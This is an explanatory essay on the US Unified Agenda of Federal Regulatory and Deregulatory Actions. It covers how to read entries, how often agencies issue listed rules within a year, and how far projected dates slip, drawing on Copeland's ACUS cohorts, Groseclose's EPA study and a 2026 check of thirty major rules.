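# How well agency rulemaking agendas predict the rules that actually arrive

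## What the Unified Agenda is and how to read an entry

The Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions is the US government's combined list of the rules its agencies are preparing. It has appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, since 1983 and online since 1995, normally each spring and fall. Each planned rule has an entry with a short description and a rough date for the agency's next step. The Regulatory Information Service Center, the federal office that compiles the list, reports in its *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions-2026* (2026) that the latest edition covers 78 agencies, from the Department of Agriculture to the Marine Mammal Commission. Every edition since fall 1995 is still online, so anyone can check whether and when the planned rules arrived.

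### How an agency makes a rule

A federal rule is a binding text that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the minimum procedure for most rules. According to Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Glossary*, the agency must publish a proposal in the Federal Register, take and consider public comments, and then leave at least 30 days between the final text and its effective date.

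The full sequence is often longer. An agency that does not yet know what it wants can begin with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM), which describes an area it might regulate and asks for information. The notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM) follows, with the draft text or its substance and the legal authority behind it, and opens the comment period. If the rule is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the draft before the agency may publish it, at both the proposal and final stages. A "major" rule, roughly one with an annual effect of $100 million or more on the economy, must usually wait 60 days before it takes effect. These steps can take years. For example, the Coast Guard published the advance notice for its plan for protected shipping lanes along the Atlantic coast in June 2020 and the proposal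 in January 2024, and the final rule is projected for November 2026.

Some rules skip the proposal. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects comments. Agencies use a direct final rule for changes they expect nobody to oppose. It takes effect on a set date unless someone files an adverse comment, in which case the agency withdraws it. Purely procedural rules need no comment period. The Department of Homeland Security's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists two rules that skip the proposal. The disaster agency FEMA plans to remove a flood standard from its regulations through an interim final rule, and the Transportation Security Administration plans a "procedural final rule" to let people apply remotely for identity cards that meet federal standards. Neither timetable has any step before the rule. The agenda entry may be the only advance public notice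 of such rules.

### What the law requires of the agenda

The Unified Agenda has two legal bases. Section 602 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to publish an agenda every April and October of rules that may have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses, nonprofits or local governments. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, extends this to all regulations under development or review. That part of the order applies even to independent regulatory agencies, which are exempt from much of the rest. According to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *About the Unified Agenda*, agendas generally omit rules on military and foreign affairs and matters of internal management. Agencies may also leave out routine regulations.

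Listing a rule does not commit the agency to issue it or to follow a schedule. Neither the Act nor the order penalizes an agency for issuing a rule that never appeared in the agenda, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2024), and agencies never finish some of the rules they list. In the official introduction to the 2026 edition, agencies are said to "have tried to predict their activities" for the coming year, but they may act early or late, drop a listed rule or issue an unlisted one.

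Since January 2025, agencies have had less freedom to issue rules they haven't listed. Executive Order 14192, better known for requiring agencies to identify ten old rules for elimination for every new one, also forbids them to issue a rule that was missing from the most recent agenda. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025) quotes the clause and its two exceptions, for rules the law requires and for rules the White House budget director has approved in writing. These exceptions are wide, but the clause still gives agencies a reason to list anything they might conceivably want to issue, since there is no penalty for listing a rule and never issuing it.

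The latest edition is at least consistent with that incentive. It has 1,119 first-time entries, and *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), by the Washington think tank American Action Forum, finds more planned actions in it than in any comparable edition of the past decade. But ten months had passed since the previous edition, and new plans would have accumulated in that time even without the incentive.

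### The five stages and the 12-month promise

Every entry is in one of five stages. The counts below for the 2026 edition come from *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), by the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center.

| Stage | What the agency expects | Entries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prerule | To decide whether or how to start, perhaps with an advance notice | 96 |
| Proposed rule | To publish a proposal, or to close the comment period on one | 1,437 |
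| Final rule | To publish a final or interim final rule, or take other final action | 985 |
| Long-term | No action within 12 months | 808 |
| Completed | Nothing further: the agency has finished or withdrawn the rule | 628 |

The first three stages make up the 2,518 "active" entries. The agenda's central promise is that the agency will take the next step on each of these within 12 months of publication. At the proposed rule stage, that step is a proposal or the end of a comment period, so only the 985 entries at the final rule stage, 39 percent of the active ones, are forecasts that a rulemaking will reach its final action within the year.

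Under the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Instructions for Reporting Regulatory Actions in the Unified Agenda* (2025), the next action in an entry's timetable determines the entry's stage. The Coast Guard published its shipping-lane proposal in January 2024, for example, but the entry is still at the proposed rule stage because the next step is to reopen the comment period. An entry goes in the long-term section if its next action has no date or is more than 12 months away. Agencies do not always follow this instruction, and a customs entry on electronic bonds is at the final rule stage with the date "To Be Determined".

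The completed stage includes withdrawals, so the 628 completed entries of 2026 are not all new rules. Agencies can also put a rulemaking on a separate "inactive" list. This list was formerly called "pending," and the public could not see it until 2017.

The 2026 edition has 3,954 entries in total. That is ordinary by recent standards, with about 2,100 to 2,700 active entries in each edition since 2021, but small by older ones. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2025* (Crews, 2025) found that the total often exceeded 4,000 through 2013 and peaked at 5,119 in the 1990s. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's 2026 table wrongly lists 37 completed actions for Fall 2024. The center's *Biden's Midnight Unified Agenda* (2024), published the week after that edition came out, gives the correct count of 453. In that earlier count, 37 is the number of completed actions in the highest-impact category, so someone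 probably copied the wrong column. As a result, the 2026 table's total for the Fall 2024 edition is also too low, at 2,915 instead of 3,331.

The number of entries also doesn't measure how much regulation is under way. The Fish and Wildlife Service has the most active entries of any agency, 128, largely because it must handle species one at a time. Of its 81 active proposed rules, 58 list a species or designate its habitat. Only 173 of the 2,518 active entries are major rules. Any success rate for the whole agenda therefore mostly reflects small and often recurring rules, and may be a poor guide to the big ones people want to forecast.

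### One entry, field by field

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements take effect only through a rule, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has to write. The entry for that rule is in the department's 2026 priorities document.

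The first four digits of a **Regulation Identifier Number (RIN)**, such as 1670-AA04, identify the agency, and the system assigns the last four characters in sequence when a rulemaking first enters the database, as the Regulatory Information Service Center's *How to Use the Unified Agenda* explains. The RIN normally stays with the rulemaking through every edition, and agencies also need it for White House review, so it is the number to search for. However, agencies sometimes merge, split or replace RINs. The electronic bonds entry, for example, changed from 1515-AE49 to 1685-AA24, and a researcher who looked up only the old number might conclude that the rule had disappeared.

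**Stage: final rule.** CISA has published its proposal and expects the final text next.

**Priority: "Other Significant", and "Major".** Agencies sort entries into five levels of priority. The highest, "Economically Significant", is for rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more, or with serious adverse effects on a sector, jobs or public health, among other things. The threshold was $200 million for part of the Biden years, so counts of the largest rules are not fully comparable across editions. The next level, "Other Significant", covers rules that the agency expects OIRA to review or that the agency's head treats as a priority. Whether a rule is "major" is a separate field with a similar but not identical legal definition. This rule is marked "major" but not "Economically Significant", although American Action Forum lists its proposed version with a cost of $1.3 billion. A search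 for economically significant entries would miss it, so it helps to search the "major" field too.

The **Legal deadline** field lists two statutory deadlines, 15 March 2024 for the proposal and 4 October 2025 for the final rule. The field distinguishes deadlines set by statute from those imposed by courts, and records which step each one applies to. CISA published the proposal on 4 April 2024, about three weeks late, and missed the deadline for the final rule.

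**Abstract.** Most of this is background, but the last lines are useful for forecasting. CISA reports there that many commenters wanted a narrower and less burdensome rule, and that it "is considering the public comments and examining options for the rulemaking". Although the rule was supposedly close to publication, this wording suggests that CISA was still deciding the rule's scope, so a forecaster could reasonably have thought the listed date less likely.

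**Timetable.** Past steps have exact dates and Federal Register citations: the proposal on 4 April 2024, an extension, a correction, and the end of the comment period on 3 July 2024. The last line is "Final Rule 05/00/26", where the double zero means the agency is predicting only the month.

The department's document dates the CIRCIA rule to May 2026, which had already passed when the White House posted the edition on 3 July. The date was carried over from the previous edition, ten months earlier, for which Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* had reported the same month. Eight of the document's fourteen entries have a next step dated March, April or May 2026. The searchable online entries seem more up to date. American Action Forum's table of upcoming major rules, which relies on the timelines in those entries, gives September for the CIRCIA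 rule, as does Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The table also gives July for two other rules that the department's document still dates to March and May. It is therefore safer to take dates from the online database than from the narrative documents published alongside it.

CISA missed the projected September date too. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

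### An irregular calendar

The Unified Agenda rarely follows the April and October schedule in the Regulatory Flexibility Act. In the Congressional Research Service's table of printing dates for 2009 to 2023, only one spring edition appeared in the Federal Register in April, in 2010, and no fall edition appeared in October. Some of this lateness is excusable because the online version usually comes out days or weeks before the printed one. But that doesn't excuse the delay of the Fall 2020 edition, which was printed on 31 March 2021, ten weeks into the next presidency.

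The government sometimes skips an edition. In 2012 the Obama administration skipped the spring edition and posted a single one in December. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported that the "Spring 2025" agenda appeared briefly on OIRA's website on 15 August 2025. It came out officially on 4 September, and no fall edition followed. By mid-2026, staff at the Competitive Enterprise Institute had "largely given up on the Agenda's timely appearance" and were compiling their own inventory of rules, according to the institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*. The White House then posted one edition for all of 2026, with no season in its title, on 3 July. The Federal Register printed its portion on 14 August.

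Gaps between editions make the agenda less useful for forecasting. The 12-month window for active entries starts at publication, but agencies fill in their forms earlier, so some dates are already out of date when the agenda is published and become more so until the next edition. CISA's May 2026 date passed during the ten-month gap, and the agenda contained no replacement until July.

### Three things to measure

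The agenda's accuracy can be measured in several ways, and the results can differ. The **arrival rate** is the share of listed rules that agencies issue within a stated period. **Coverage** is the share of issued rules that were listed beforehand. **Slip** is the time between an entry's projected date and the actual publication date.

> arrival rate = listed rules issued within the period ÷ all listed rules
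>
> coverage = issued rules with an earlier entry ÷ all issued rules
>
> slip = publication date − projected date

Suppose an agency lists 100 rules, issues 60 of them within the year, and issues 20 more that it never listed. Its arrival rate is 60 percent, and its coverage is 75 percent (60 of the 80 rules issued). The arrival rate helps readers judge whether a listed rule will be issued, while coverage helps them judge how often the agency issues rules it hasn't listed. Neither figure means much alone, because an agency could raise its coverage to 100 percent by listing every idea it has, which would lower its arrival rate.

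A careful study also has to state the choices each measure depends on. For an entry at the proposed rule stage, an on-time arrival may be only a proposal. Agencies don't promise action on long-term entries in the coming year, so a 12-month arrival rate should exclude them, although some arrive early.

Slip depends a good deal on which edition's projected date is used. Counting from the end of the projected month, the CIRCIA rule was 41 days late on 10 November by the 2026 edition and 163 days late by the previous one. Both figures were still growing because the rule had not been published. The main problem with the measure is that slip is final only once a rule is published, so an average over published rules leaves out those still waiting, some of which will turn out to be the latest of all.

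## How often a listed rule arrives within the year

In the best count available, agencies had issued about half of the major final rules they expected within 12 months, even after 16 months. The count comes from *The Unified Agenda: Proposals for Reform* (2015), which Curtis Copeland, a former rulemaking specialist at the Congressional Research Service, wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). ACUS is a federal agency that studies how other agencies work and recommends improvements. The report also covers projected dates, discontinued entries and unlisted rules, but its arrival rates are the natural starting point for a forecast.

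### Copeland's two cohorts

Copeland chose a fixed group of agenda entries, called a cohort, and then checked what became of each one. Working backwards from published rules would have missed the listed rules that never appeared.

Copeland's main cohort was the entries in the Spring 2013 edition that were marked "economically significant" or "major" and for which the agency had predicted a proposal or a final rule. Copeland followed them for 16 months, which gave agencies four months beyond the agenda's 12-month window, and compared the results with those for the Spring 2010 edition.

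| Edition | Predicted proposals that had not appeared | Predicted final rules that had not appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2010 | 50% | 43% |
| Spring 2013 | 41% | 46% |

The differences between the rows may be due to chance. The figure for final rules rose by three points, which is two rules in a group of 65 entries. The figure for proposals fell by nine points, but each cohort would need about 230 proposals for a gap of that size to stand out clearly from chance. A cohort of major proposals is very unlikely to be that large, because American Action Forum counts at most 236 active major rules, across all stages, in any comparable edition since 2017. The safest reading is that between two-fifths and half of the predicted actions were missing both times.

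The similarity between the columns is more surprising. In 2013, rules at the final stage were apparently slightly less likely to arrive within the year than those at the proposal stage, even though a final-stage rule has usually been through a proposal and a comment period. The nature of some of those final rules partly explains this.

### Recounting the 2013 final rules

In Copeland's 2013 cohort, 33 of the 65 predicted final rules arrived, or 51 percent. Copeland initially found 28 published rules, and the other 37 seemed to be unpublished. Agencies had closed seven of those 37, two by withdrawing the rule, and the other five count as arrivals. The 46 percent for 2013 is the share of rules still open (30 of 65), so the remaining 54 percent includes the two withdrawals.

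| Outcome after 16 months | Entries | Share of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | 33 | 51% |
| Withdrawn | 2 | 3% |
| Open, and would only confirm an interim rule already in force | 12 | 18% |
| Open, all others | 18 | 28% |

The 12 confirmations are "final" rules that agencies list after issuing interim final rules, to answer comments and confirm or adjust the text. Agencies have little reason to hurry with them because the requirements already apply. These 12 count as not yet issued if the question is whether a final rule will appear in the Federal Register, but as already in effect if the question is whether a company will have to comply. Counting them as in effect, 45 of the 65 entries (69 percent) had produced a rule.

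A third option is to drop the confirmations, since they are not really new rules. That leaves 33 issued out of 53, or 62 percent. This figure is probably too high, because some of the 33 may also have been confirmations, and a fair count would remove those too. If five were, for example, the rate would be 28 of 48, or 58 percent.

It is unclear whether the 2010 figures had the same corrections. If the 43 percent for that year already leaves out closed entries, it should be compared with 46 percent for 2013, and the rate barely changed. If it is a raw count of rules with no publication, the 2013 equivalent is 37 of 65, or 57 percent, and agencies did noticeably worse that year. Chance could explain even that gap if the 2010 cohort was about as large. The uncertainty is still a reason to rely on the 2013 recount rather than average the two years into a single rate.

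### How much 65 cases can tell

If the 65 entries were a random sample of all the major final rules that agencies predict, the standard 95 percent interval around 33 out of 65 would run from about 39 to 63 percent. The data are therefore consistent with either two-fifths or three-fifths of such rules arriving within 16 months.

The real uncertainty is wider because rules don't arrive independently of one another. A government shutdown or a new White House instruction can delay dozens at once. Barack Obama was also president throughout both of Copeland's follow-up periods, so neither cohort shows what happens to a list when a new president takes office.

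The agenda is still informative if half of the listed rules arrive within the year. In Recommendation 2015-1 (2015), which drew on Copeland's work, ACUS concluded that the agenda works "reasonably well as a predictor of some agency actions" and less well in other respects. That conclusion is generous if the standard is the agencies' own 12-month promise, but fairer if listed rules are compared with rules picked from news reports or campaign speeches, which may not even have an official drafting them.

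### Open entries are undecided, not failed

After 16 months, 30 of the 65 rules had neither appeared nor been withdrawn. These 30 count as "no" if the question is whether the agency will publish the rule within 16 months, but whether it will ever publish them remains unknown. Copeland's count shows only that the final success rate lies between 51 percent, if agencies issued none of the 30, and 97 percent (63 of 65), if they issued all of them.

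The entries with a known outcome are badly biased toward success. Agencies issued 33 of those 35 rules, or 94 percent, but an agency has to publish a rule it finishes, whereas it can leave one it has lost interest in on the agenda for years. Successes therefore show up promptly, while many of the failures stay in the "open" group.

ACUS notes that agencies occasionally remove entries without explanation, and in 2015 the public could not yet see the "pending" list. The agency may have finished the missing rule, abandoned it, merged it with another or set it aside, so a researcher who follows a cohort should search the Federal Register for every missing RIN before recording an outcome.

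Undecided entries cause a further problem when a researcher combines editions and has followed some entries for longer than others. Take 100 entries, all followed for at least six months, of which agencies issue 20 in that time. Of the 80 that remain, the researcher has followed only 40 for a full year, and agencies issue 10 of these in the second six months. A simple count gives 30 issued out of 100, or 30 percent. But the other 40 have not had their second six months yet, so they should not count against the rate. The correct method takes each period separately:

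> share still open after six months = 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80
>
> share of those still open after six more = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75
>
> share issued within the year = 1 − (0.80 × 0.75) = 40 percent

This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who join a trial at different times. Copeland's 2013 final rules did not need it because they all had the same 16 months of follow-up, but adding newer editions to that cohort would require it.

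### From 16 months to other periods

Few forecasting questions run for exactly 16 months. The simplest way to convert the rate is to assume that an open rule has the same chance of being issued in every month. If 33 of 65 rules arrived in 16 months, 32 of 65 did not, and the constant monthly chance that produces this result is:

> monthly chance = 1 − (32 ÷ 65)^(1/16) ≈ 4.3 percent

The share that arrives within any number of months *t* is then:

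> share issued within *t* months = 1 − (32 ÷ 65)^(*t*/16)

For 12 months, this gives 1 − 0.492^0.75, or about 41 percent. The ranges in the table below come from applying the same conversion to both ends of the 39 to 63 percent interval.

| Period | Implied share issued | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12% | 9–17% |
| 6 months | 23% | 17–31% |
| 12 months | 41% | 31–52% |
| 16 months (observed) | 51% | 39–63% |
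| 24 months | 65% | 52–77% |

Simple proportion would give 38 percent for 12 months, which is close, but at 32 months it would predict that agencies issue 102 percent of their rules. The formula also treats the two withdrawn rules as if an agency could still issue them. Handling them separately changes each figure by less than one percentage point.

The 41 percent is an estimate that rests on this assumption. Even if the assumption is wrong, the 12-month rate for this cohort cannot have been above 51 percent, because the 33 issued rules include every one that came out in the first 12 months.

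The same conversion works for proposals. If 59 percent of the predicted proposals had appeared after 16 months, about 49 percent would have appeared within 12 months and 28 percent within six. These percentages don't include the final rules that may follow.

The formula also works partway through the year. If an entry is still open five months after publication, the rule has a 27 percent chance of arriving in the remaining seven months of the 12-month window, compared with 41 percent for the full year. Applying the full-year figure later in the year is an easy mistake, and the error grows as the deadline approaches.

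### When a constant chance misleads

The assumption of a constant monthly chance is most obviously wrong when an entry has a near date. American Action Forum lists 30 major rules that agencies were to finalize between July and September 2026 according to their agenda timetables, including 19 in July. The table above implies that about four of the 30 would arrive within three months, while the agencies predicted all 30. The true number should be in between. An agency that gives a July date in an agenda published in July may well have a finished text, so its rule should be given a higher chance than one due the following spring. However, the 30 also include the cyber incident rule, for which CISA missed its September date.

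The type of rule may matter as well as its listed dates. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which sets many federal health payment rates every year, had 21 of the 173 active major rules in the 2026 edition and 13 of the 59 completed ones, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. That is about six completed rules for every ten active ones. All other agencies together had 46 completed and 152 active, or about three for every ten. These ratios are only a rough measure of speed because completed entries can include withdrawals, but they suggest that an average completion rate for all major rules is too low for yearly payment rules and too high for most others.

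Because of this variety, the quick rules leave the list first and the remaining entries are increasingly slow ones. If half the rules in a cohort had a 10 percent chance of arriving each month and the other half had a 1.4 percent chance, agencies would issue about 51 percent of them in 16 months, as in Copeland's data. They would issue 28 percent in the first six months, compared with 23 percent under a constant chance, and 44 percent in the first 12. But by month 16, about four-fifths of the open entries would be slow ones, and a rule still open then would have only a 26 percent chance of arriving in the next 12 months. Under the constant-chance formula, that chance would still be 41 percent.

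The two speeds are invented, and we can't tell from Copeland's published totals how large the effect is, but its direction is almost certain. The 41 percent suits an entry that has recently reached the final rule stage, and the forecast should be lower the longer an entry has been stuck there.

ACUS recommends that agencies apply a similar test. When an entry has been at the proposed or final rule stage for three or more consecutive editions, the agency should reconsider whether action is likely within 12 months. If it isn't, the agency should move the entry to the long-term section or, if work has stopped, remove it with a note on what happened. An agency that is unsure should explain why in the entry. These recommendations are not binding, so forecasters should not assume that agencies have followed them. Forecasters can apply the three-edition test themselves by searching for the entry's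 RIN in earlier editions.

The test is triggered by an entry's third appearance, which now takes longer to arrive. With two editions a year, it comes about 12 months after the first. The last three editions came out in December 2024, September 2025 and July 2026, a span of about 19 months, so counting months is now better than counting editions.

### Why predicted rules do not arrive

Officials gave Copeland several explanations for the missing rules. Agencies are often optimistic about how fast they can work, and their priorities shift after they submit their entries. People outside the agencies press them to keep rules on the agenda. Sometimes the analysis a rule needs isn't ready.

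These are the officials' own explanations for their failures, and they don't show how many rules each cause delayed. They are plausible, though, and they affect a forecast differently. If an agency was merely optimistic, the rule is probably still coming, but later than projected. A later date won't improve the forecast much if the agency's priorities have changed, because nobody may be working on the rule. The two cases can look identical in the agenda for a year or more, since in both the projected date passes and the agency then changes it.

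Outside pressure is the most troublesome explanation for anyone who treats a listing as a forecast. When an agency removes an entry, the rule's supporters can see that it has given up, and they may complain. Leaving the entry in has almost no downside. Agencies therefore list some rules that they want to be seen considering but don't expect to finish. A likely sign is an abstract that stays the same while the date is postponed by a year in each edition.

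Missing analysis matters most for economically significant rules, the kind Copeland studied. Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to assess in detail the costs and benefits of these rules and of reasonable alternatives. A routine fishing quota or airspace change needs much less analysis. This alone is reason not to apply the 51 percent figure to the whole agenda.

ACUS also notes that agencies may have limited time or staff to prepare their entries, so some errors have little to do with the rule itself. An agency can misjudge a rule's significance or put the rule in the long-term section when action is close. Two agencies writing a rule jointly can describe it differently in their separate entries. A researcher who builds a cohort from the "major" field will inherit these errors and will also miss rules that agencies have not yet classified. American Action Forum found 127 rulemakings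 due between July and September 2026 that agencies had not yet classified as major or not, more than four times the 30 on its list.

### A rough check for the whole agenda

No study since Copeland's appears to have tracked what happened to the entries in an edition of the agenda. The GW Regulatory Studies Center and American Action Forum count the entries in each new edition but do not trace those in earlier ones. Nou and Stiglitz assembled a much larger dataset, covering 1983 to 2014, but they started from rules in the Federal Register and checked whether agencies had disclosed them beforehand, so their results do not show what share of listed rules arrived.

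The published counts allow a crude check. Each edition of the agenda reports the actions agencies have completed since the previous one, so the two editions after a spring agenda together cover roughly a year. Their total of completed actions can be compared with the number of active entries in that spring agenda. The figures below use the GW Regulatory Studies Center's counts.

| Starting edition | Active entries | Completed in the next two editions | Ratio |
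|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 2,551 | 1,041 | 41% |
| Spring 2022 | 2,673 | 910 | 34% |
| Spring 2023 | 2,617 | 1,120 | 43% |

These ratios are best read as an approximate ceiling, not as arrival rates, and their resemblance to Copeland's converted 41 percent is a coincidence. The completed actions include withdrawals, as well as rules that began the year in the long-term section or were not on the list at all. The active entries include many at the proposed rule stage, which agencies never promised to finish within the year. Agencies turned at most about two-fifths of all the active entries in those three editions into final rules within a year, and probably a good deal fewer. The ceiling is approximate because a few finished rules may have left the agenda without a record.

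About 40 percent remains a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a major rule at the final stage will be issued within 12 months, but it may be somewhat high for the 2026 edition. Copeland's cohorts predate Executive Order 14192, which may have led agencies to list more rules that they never issue. The mix of rules has also changed. The administration classes 74 of the 173 active major rules as deregulatory and 45 as regulatory. Repealing a rule normally takes the same proposal, comment period and final text as writing one, but an agency may move faster on a repeal that the president has ordered. The first effect would lower the rate and the second would raise it, and without a newer cohort there is no good way to tell which is larger.

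## How far projected dates slip and how well entries describe the rule

An agenda entry usually gives a month for the rule's next step. These dates are often wrong by months, but nearly always in the same direction, so a forecaster can partly correct them. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) describes the dates in its *Semiannual reg agenda Fall 2015* (2015) as estimates and "not commitments to act on or by the date shown". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used almost the same wording in 1992 and called its dates "honest estimates".

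### How late the EPA's rules came

The fullest count of missed dates is more than thirty years old. Groseclose (1994), in *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda*, followed 164 of the EPA's Clean Air Act rulemakings through seven editions of its agenda, from October 1989 to November 1992. For each projected date, Groseclose checked whether the EPA had postponed it by the next edition and, if the EPA published the rule, how late it came. (Groseclose calls a postponement a "slip" and a late publication a "miss".)

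| | Proposals | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Projected dates compared with publication | 84 | 47 |
| Dates missed | 72 (86%) | 38 (81%) |
| Average slip when missed | 144 days | 114 days |
| Median slip when missed | 116 days | 65 days |
| Projected dates compared with the next edition | 186 | 63 |
| Dates postponed | 150 (81%) | 52 (83%) |
| Average postponement | 173 days | 172 days |

The final-rule column covers only rules that had already reached the final stage. The EPA was hardly more punctual with these than with proposals, even though most of the work on them should already have been done. When it missed a date, it was late by an average of almost five months for proposals and nearly four months for final rules.

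The average for final rules is much higher than the median because a few rules were extremely late, one by 517 days. Both figures also exclude the dates the EPA met. Counting those as zero days late lowers the average slip to about 123 days for proposals and 92 days for final rules.

The EPA met 9 of the 47 projected dates for final rules and missed half of the other 38 by 65 days or less, so 28 of the 47 rules (60 percent) had come out by about two months after the projected date. Proposed rules took almost four months to reach a similar share (48 of 84, or 57 percent).

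These figures count dates, and the 84 proposal dates come from 41 rules because a rule that waited through several editions had several dates. Slow rules so weigh more heavily in the averages. Counting by rule would hardly change the share of misses, since 36 of the 41 rules missed at least one proposal date, and 22 of the 26 published final rules missed at least one final date.

A bigger concern is that the figures come from one program in unusual years. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required the EPA to produce 55 rules and 30 guidance documents within two years, about five times the air program's previous workload, while the program's funding rose by only 66 percent. Yet the rules required by the amendments were not clearly later than rules overall. The EPA missed 85 percent of their proposal dates, compared with 86 percent overall, and the average delay was 109 days, compared with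 144 overall. It did worse on their final dates, missing 95 percent, compared with 81 percent overall. The extra work may explain some of the lateness, but probably not most of it.

Some of the smaller figures in Groseclose's appendix are unreliable. It gives an average slip of 20 days for five missed proposal dates under court deadlines, but one of the five was 284 days late. The shortest slip was nine days, so the average must have been at least 64. The appendix also gives 20 days as the median, so someone probably entered the same number twice. The main averages have no such contradiction.

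### Dates that keep moving

The postponements are more striking than the missed dates. The EPA published an agenda about every six months, and at each edition it postponed four out of five proposal dates, by an average of almost six months. Averaged over all 186 dates, including those that didn't move, the postponement was about 140 days:

> average postponement per edition = (150 × 173) ÷ 186 ≈ 140 days
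>
> progress toward the date = 182 − 140 ≈ 42 days per edition

In the six months between editions, a proposal that remained unpublished came only about six weeks closer to its projected date. At that pace, a proposal projected for six months away would take about two years to arrive. Many rules did better, but this count leaves them out because they had been published by the next edition.

At the final stage, the EPA moved 52 of 63 projected dates later and 4 earlier. If the dates had been unbiased estimates, it would have moved them earlier about as often as later. Groseclose concludes from such figures that honesty "has become a forgotten standard". The dates were biased, but the figures can't show that the bias was deliberate, because the optimism that officials described to Copeland would produce much the same record.

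The EPA wrote "00/00/00" instead of a date at least once for 52 of the 164 rulemakings. It withdrew 9 of the 21 rulemakings that had no date for the proposal and 7 of the 15 that had reached the final stage but had no date for the final rule, compared with 26 of all 164, or 16 percent. When it did issue the final rule, publication came an average of 808 days after the first undated listing. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to treat a modern entry marked "To Be Determined" as an ordinary final-stage rule with a missing date.

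### The last date is usually close

Copeland, whose 2013 cohort supplied the arrival rate for major rules, also found that the last date an agency projected before publishing a rule was usually right to within a month or two. However, the agency had often postponed the rule repeatedly before giving that date. In the extreme case, entries from 2004 to 2014 presented a rule on infant formula as imminent.

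Two editions a year for ten years would give that rule about twenty projected dates, of which at most one or two could have been right to within a couple of months. Someone looking back from 2014 at only the last projected date would think the agency had predicted well, even though the 2005 entry would have been off by about nine years.

Copeland's finding is hard to use in advance because nobody knows which projected date is the last until the rule comes out. It does show that agencies can predict publication reasonably well once a rule is nearly finished. A near date deserves more trust if separate evidence shows that the text is ready. Without that evidence, a date one month away may be just the latest in a long series of projections.

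### Why published rules understate the delay

Groseclose's average slips include only rules that the EPA had published by November 1992. Because they leave out rules that were still pending, they understate the delay to expect for an entry whose rule has not been published and may never be.

Suppose ten rules are due in January. The agency publishes five of them three months late, and the other five are still missing the following January. The average slip among the published rules is three months. But the other five are already 12 months late, so the average for all ten will be at least seven and a half months:

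> (5 × 3 + 5 × 12) ÷ 10 = 7.5 months

It will be longer than that unless the agency publishes all five at once, and it has no meaningful value if the agency abandons some of them.

The same effect shows up in the EPA data. Only 11 rules went from first listing to publication within the three years of the study. On average, they came out 104 days after their first projected date, which is less than the average length of a single postponement for a final-stage rule (172 days). These rules had to move quickly to be published before the study ended.

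Copeland's cohort avoids the problem because it includes rules that were never published. The 46 percent of final rules still open after 16 months were all at least four months late. Among the EPA's published final rules that missed their projected dates, the median delay was only about two months.

A forecaster can deal with this by separating the chance that the rule arrives at all from its likely slip if it does:

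> chance of publication by a given day = chance that the agency publishes the rule × share of published rules that had come out by that point

The constant-chance formula gave a major final-stage rule a 65 percent chance of arriving within two years. In Groseclose's data, 19 percent of projected final dates were met, and 60 percent were met or missed by no more than about two months. If the projected date is well within those two years, the chance of publication on time is 0.65 × 0.19, or about 12 percent. The chance of publication by two months after the projected date is 0.65 × 0.60, or about 39 percent. These estimates are rough because the two data sets cover different decades and different kinds of rules, but they are still better than adding four months to the projected date and treating the result as likely.

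### Thirty rules due by September 2026

A newer but incomplete test uses American Action Forum's list of 30 major final rules due between July and September, drawn from the 2026 edition. OIRA publishes lists of the rules it is still reviewing, and a rule still on one of these lists after its projected month is certainly late.

OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), dated 8 September, and its *Executive Order Review Search Results*, as of 22 October, together resolve nine of the 30 cases. All nine missed their projected month. The slips below run from the end of that month to the last date the rule was known to be under review, which is 10 November for the cyber incident rule.

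| Final rule | Projected | Reached OIRA | Slip, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of carbon standards for power plants | July | 14 May | 39 days |
| Drone flights beyond the operator's sight | July | 10 July | 83 days |
| Price transparency in health coverage | July | 27 July | 39 days |
| Stablecoin rules under the GENIUS Act | July | 27 August | 39 days |
| Changes to the HIPAA health privacy rule | August | 2 April | 52 days |
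| Veterans' benefits for toxic exposure | August | 3 April | 52 days |
| Discrimination in apprenticeship programs | August | 12 August | 8 days |
| Cyber incident reporting (CIRCIA) | September | 1 October | 41 days |
| Automatic transfer of retirement accounts | September | 14 September | 22 days |

At least nine of the 30 rules, or 30 percent, missed their projected month, and the true share could be far higher. This method can only find late rules, so nine late rules out of nine does not mean a miss rate of 100 percent. The other 21 are unresolved. A rule absent from both lists may have come out on time, come out late, or never reached OIRA.

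The five rules due in August give the best idea of what the full count might be, because the September list came out only eight days after that month ended. Three of the five were still under review. The same list could show only those July rules that were more than five weeks late, and it included 4 of 19. Five rules are far too few for a reliable rate, but the August result gives no reason to think that dates have become dependable since Groseclose's study.

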